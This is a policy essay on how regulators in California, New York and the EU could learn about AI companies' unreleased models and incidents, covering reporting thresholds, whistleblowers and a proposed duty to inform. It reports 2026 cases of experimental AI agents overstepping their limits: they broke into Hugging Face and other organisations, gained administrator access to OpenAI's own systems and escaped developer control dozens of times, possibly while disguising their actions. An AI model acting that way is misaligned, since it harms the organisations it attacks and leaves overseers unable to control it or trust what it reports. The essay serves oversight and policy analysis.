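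A company may not have to answer a regulator's questions about its unreleased models. The AI Office can request only what it needs to check compliance, and a company could reply that the AI Act doesn't apply to those models. The American state AI laws don't oblige companies to answer such questions. If a company did send a list of its unreleased models, the regulator couldn't tell whether it was complete unless it had information from another source.

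### Would the companies have had to report the 2026 break-ins?

A regulator's most direct source is the company's own incident reports. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three other organizations, all during tests. Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force. The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The table compares both companies' break-ins with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

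| Kind of incident | The 2026 break-ins | Report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but no known harm close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Models escaped their developers' control, but no known injuries | No |
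| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | Depends on whether the models deceived their developers | Probably not |

The fourth kind excludes deception that happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't have covered an agent that also deceived OpenAI. But the company could argue that hacking well involves hiding, so a test of hacking naturally elicits deception too.

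An agent that escapes through a flaw in its test environment has got around a control, but it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. If so, poor monitoring may explain the escape better than concealment does.

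Another episode in the complaint comes closer to meeting the definition. Bonta alleges that swarms of experimental agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If those agents disguised what they were doing, OpenAI may have had to report it. The evidence would be in OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI would be the first to decide whether the definition applied.

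So none of these incidents clearly required a report, but that was partly luck. Bonta says OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. If an attack like that had disrupted a hospital and injured one patient, the company would have had to tell California within 15 days. That period starts only when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face.

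The definition in the EU's Code of Practice fits these events better. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning of them. Kwon and Casper read this duty as covering a model's whole lifecycle, even if the company never releases it. But the Code applies only to models that the AI Act covers, and it is disputed whether the Act covers unreleased models.

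Few people now defend California's definition. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, tougher bill. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### What the state learned anyway

California used an investigation to learn about incidents at OpenAI that no reporting law had revealed. The attorney general could start asking questions once OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Jordan Mills, 2026). OpenAI then admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

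Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the same accusation of obstruction. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. Bonta sued for public nuisance and unfair competition, not for breaking SB 53.

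These events count partly against Kwon and Casper. The attorney general relied on California's general law on business conduct, so he could demand information without first proving that an AI law applied. But he needed a reason to start, which he had because the agents had attacked a company that noticed. The attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure had no outside victim, so the state might never have heard of it if it had been the only incident.

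Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted something like this. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The press has helped. In September 2026, Madison Mills's *Scoop* (2026), in Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The gap between that figure and OpenAI's 80 presumably comes from different definitions of an incident, but a regulator would need the companies' records to be sure.

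There is no official count yet of the incident reports the office received in 2026 to use for comparison, because California's annual reports on incidents don't begin until 2027. Journalists can't count the incident reports either, because the law exempts them from public records requests, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out.

Victims and other outsiders can also send reports to the office. Under the text of the law as Counsel Stack reproduces it, officials must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Hugging Face could have filed a report, but the office would not have had to review it.

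Rival companies have the expertise to spot trouble and a motive to report it, but informing on another company is risky for one with incidents of its own to explain. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that other AI companies came forward with their own incidents after OpenAI's disclosure. That was useful, but those companies were reporting on themselves rather than on each other. In the EU, businesses that build products on another company's model can complain formally to the AI Office, but they know only the models that the company sells them.

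The AI Act's scientific panel has a similar limit. Its October 2026 warning about unreported incidents was probably as specific as outsiders could make it.

### Employees who come forward

Kwon and Casper think the people who work with the internal models may be the only reliable source about violations, but they don't expect too much of these employees. An employee has to notice a problem, understand that a regulator would care about it and accept a career risk that legal protection reduces but doesn't remove. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away equity that departing staff had already earned if they criticized the company.

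SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester clearly qualifies, and security staff who would investigate a break-in probably do too. An engineer who trains models might not, even though they may be the first to see a model misbehave. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) has a harsh headline, but it is right that late amendments narrowed the group by removing contractors.

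California's general labor law helps some of the others, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. It does little for an employee who reports a danger when the company has broken no law, such as a theft of weights that hurts nobody and that the company may legally keep quiet about. SB 53 also sets no deadline for the attorney general to deal with a tip, whereas the intelligence agencies' inspector general has 14 days.

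Illinois also reserves its AI whistleblower channel for "covered employees". Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, as in California, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois employees can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The hotline gives them an obvious place to start, but it is better known for wage complaints, and its staff would need to be able to recognize a serious report about an AI model.

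New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's general labor law protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. As written, this covers more people than SB 53 does, but New York does not require AI companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Spangler reports that in September 2026 the attorney general's office published an alert about a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

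The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and can answer officials' follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, so it is much broader than SB 53.

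But the directive works through the laws of the member states, and most of the people who know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models work in California. SB 53 protects them if they go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who wrote to Brussels would probably know more than a colleague in Dublin, but would be taking a bigger risk.

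### Who would read the reports?

The regulators have few staff. The European Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding, innovation and other policy. Christoph says the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, though he gives no number, and that even fewer outside experts could evaluate such models. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has added to the AI Office's work.

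New York started later. Its oversight office announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Marc Gilman, who will be deputy director, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, a background that suits an office that will mostly read companies' filings. The attorney general's new enforcement unit had a leader by mid-November and was still hiring, according to EconoTimes.

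Relative to the number of people it would oversee, an AI regulator with 160 staff would be far bigger than the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee has a few dozen staff to oversee agencies that employ roughly 100,000 people, while OpenAI and Anthropic each employ only thousands. The Justice Department's inspector general has about 500 staff for a department of more than 110,000 people, including the FBI.

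Staff numbers therefore can't be the main reason intelligence committees learn things. Two Senate staffers reading cables at night learned what the CIA's briefings had omitted, and in three weeks two visiting researchers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. All four had the original records or something close to them. A regulator with 160 staff but no right to see such records might learn less.

A regulator still needs enough staff to handle the work. Some of the incident reports that New York requires within 72 hours will arrive outside working hours. Someone also has to read every large developer's summary each quarter and compare it with the previous one.

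Once a regulator has the information, expertise matters more than headcount. The nuclear inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the boric acid but didn't understand what it meant. Governments can attract people who would do better, but so can AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, notes that one of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

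But an expert can't interpret a model that nobody has mentioned. The duty to inform probably matters most for finding out that something exists. The intelligence committees can manage with a few dozen staff largely because the agencies must report to them. The CIA's false briefings show that such a duty does little unless someone can check what is reported, which again takes experts with access to records. But the duty does at least make silence an offense, whereas a company can now often stay silent lawfully.

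### What a duty to inform would have to say

British financial firms must already tell their regulator anything about themselves that it would reasonably expect to know. In 2010 the insurer Prudential planned to buy a large Asian rival, and the regulator learned of the plan only after it had leaked to the press. The regulator later fined two Prudential companies a total of £30 million, partly for breaking this rule. Prudential had to disclose the plan whether or not the regulator asked about it.

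An AI law could use much the same sentence. A general duty would cover events that no legislator had thought of, such as a model finding flaws in widely used encryption. But companies' lawyers would read it narrowly, and an American court might refuse to fine a company for breaking such a vague rule, so the law would also need a list of specific things to report.

The first item should be the model itself. The duty to report it could apply when a company begins a large training run, and again when staff first use the model for real work, whether or not the company plans to release it. Kwon and Casper compare two tests for deciding which internal uses matter. One is based on what a model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. The other is based on the computing power used to run it. The first test targets the risk better but is harder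 for a regulator to verify, while the second may catch the wrong models. A law could use both and require a company to report any model that meets either one.

The second item is incidents, including those that hurt nobody. The law could require a company to report every case in which a model entered a system without permission, whether inside or outside the company and whether or not it happened during a test. All the break-ins of 2026 would have qualified. There may be tens of thousands of incidents, though, so a small office would be overwhelmed unless the law sorted them by severity. American nuclear plants must report events within one, four or eight hours, depending on severity, and have longer for some less serious ones. An AI company could report the worst incidents within a day and list the rest in a monthly log.

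The law would also have to require companies to look for incidents. If the duty to report starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring will have less to report than a careful one. OpenAI could not have told anyone about the Hugging Face attack before discovering it. A better rule would require companies to monitor their internal models, keep the logs for several years and report what a reasonable company would have noticed.

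Finally, someone has to be answerable for gaps in what a company reports. A named executive could sign a statement every quarter that the list of models and incidents was complete, and the regulator could demand the records behind it. Kwon and Casper mention holding executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent what internal models can do, and blocking a company's releases until it shows that it is complying internally. A signed list would also help whistleblowers. An engineer with a vague worry about a model may not know whom to tell or whether it matters, but if the model is missing from a list that the company has sworn is complete, the engineer knows that the company has broken the law.

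California may move partway in this direction. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state see how companies use AI to automate AI research. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to build its own successors. Newsom recently signed two laws that should help supply the testers, one on independent verification organizations and one creating a register of AI auditors. His term ends in January 2027, so the next governor will have to take up the rest with the legislature.
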